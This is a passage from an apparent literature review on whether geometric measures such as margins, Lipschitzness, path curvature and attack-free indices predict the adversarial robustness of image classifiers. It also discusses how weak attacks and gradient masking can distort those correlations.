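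The correlation is strong, but the comparison includes both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so it may partly reflect the difference between the two groups. The eigenvalues also depend on the scale of the logits. Khachaturov and Mullins conclude that effective dimensionality is a better measure than existing boundary-based ones, but they didn't compute boundary thickness or margins on the same networks.

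In *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, Xu and Zhang (2024) combine the size of each layer's weights with the curvature of the loss in that layer to form an index. Rescaling the weights without changing the network's function leaves the index unchanged. They report that the index correlates strongly with the robust generalization gap during adversarial training, but this doesn't establish how well it predicts robust accuracy.

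### Path length and image size

No published study appears to have tested path length or image size alongside margins across many networks. The MNIST results for the volume penalty cover only a few networks and do not include robust accuracy measured with attacks.

The closest evidence from many networks is about how far an attack moves the output. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, local Lipschitzness and the KL divergence both measure this movement. Their correlations (τ) with test robust accuracy were −0.40 and −0.45, so networks whose outputs moved less tended to be more robust. The clean margin, which measures how far the output starts from a change of decision, had a τ of only −0.14. The attacked margin reflects both the starting distance and the movement, and its τ was 0.60. We would expect this if movement matters only relative to the margin, but the attacked margin also has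 an advantage because it nearly measures robust accuracy on the training data.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compared logit displacement with the margin on 84 trained networks. It used them to predict whether each unperturbed image was classified correctly, not whether an attack could change the decision. Among images with similar margins, displacement distinguished correct from incorrect classifications better than chance in only 37 of the 84 networks. Adding displacement and a related consistency score to a margin-based model raised its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random correctly classified image above a random misclassified one, by 0.003. Most images whose predicted class changed under perturbation had small margins.

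*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) examined the shape of a path instead of its length, measuring how sharply the output path bends as the input moves through a sequence of images. Adversarial training made the output paths of a ResNet-50 straighter than the input paths. Training for shift invariance straightened them only slightly, and networks robust to image corruptions showed no reduction in curvature. Straightness therefore seems related to adversarial training in particular, but a straight path can still be long enough to cross the boundary.

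*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) followed inputs along the path of a 20-step PGD attack on small Fashion-MNIST networks. The average loss at each step and the alignment between successive gradients looked similar in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks much better, partly because this count comes from almost the same test as robust accuracy. An input misclassified at any step has an adversarial example within the allowed radius.

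### How weak attacks can mislead

Attacks can overestimate robust accuracy, and a measure that correlates with this error can look predictive even when it has no relation to true robustness. Suppose five networks all have a true robust accuracy of 40% but mask their gradients to different degrees. A weak attack might give estimates of 40%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 80%, with higher estimates for networks with smaller gradients. The input-gradient norm would then have a τ of −1 with measured robust accuracy.

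The risk is greater when the measure and the target use the same attack. If PGD misses a harmful direction, the estimated robust accuracy is too high and the estimated local Lipschitzness is too low. The two then agree because both estimates contain the same error, which can be very large, as it was for the ResNet-50 trained at a high softmax temperature.

The error can also vary systematically between networks. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) computed a margin-based score for 42 encoders from a 10-step PGD attack. The score predicted which encoders would lose the most measured robustness when the attack ran for 100 steps (Spearman correlation 0.833). A margin-based measure can therefore correlate with the error of a short attack as well as with robustness.

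Kim and colleagues used 10-step PGD because running AutoAttack on all their networks would have taken at least a year on six graphics cards. They checked 30 RobustBench networks and found that the gaps between training and test robust accuracy under the two attacks were almost linearly related, with two exceptions. One exception was trained with MMA, which increases adversarial distance directly and also produced the network with a τ of 0.28 in the margin-consistency tests. The check supports PGD estimates of the gap more than PGD estimates of robust accuracy, because an error that raises training and test accuracy equally cancels out in the gap. Short attacks are still commonly used to measure the gap. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) includes AutoAttack in its tests of robust accuracy but reports the gap under 10-step PGD.

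Computing the measure without an attack and the target with a strong one reduces the risk of shared errors. *Auto-ART* (2026) did this with RDI, an attack-free index, on ten of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench. RDI's τ with robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.82, so about 41 of the 45 pairs of networks were in the same order. *Auto-ART* also includes a check for hidden gradients, which detected 11 of 12 known cases. Ten networks from the top of one leaderboard are a narrow sample, so the correlation doesn't show how well RDI would rank networks as varied as the 1,344 that Kim and colleagues trained.
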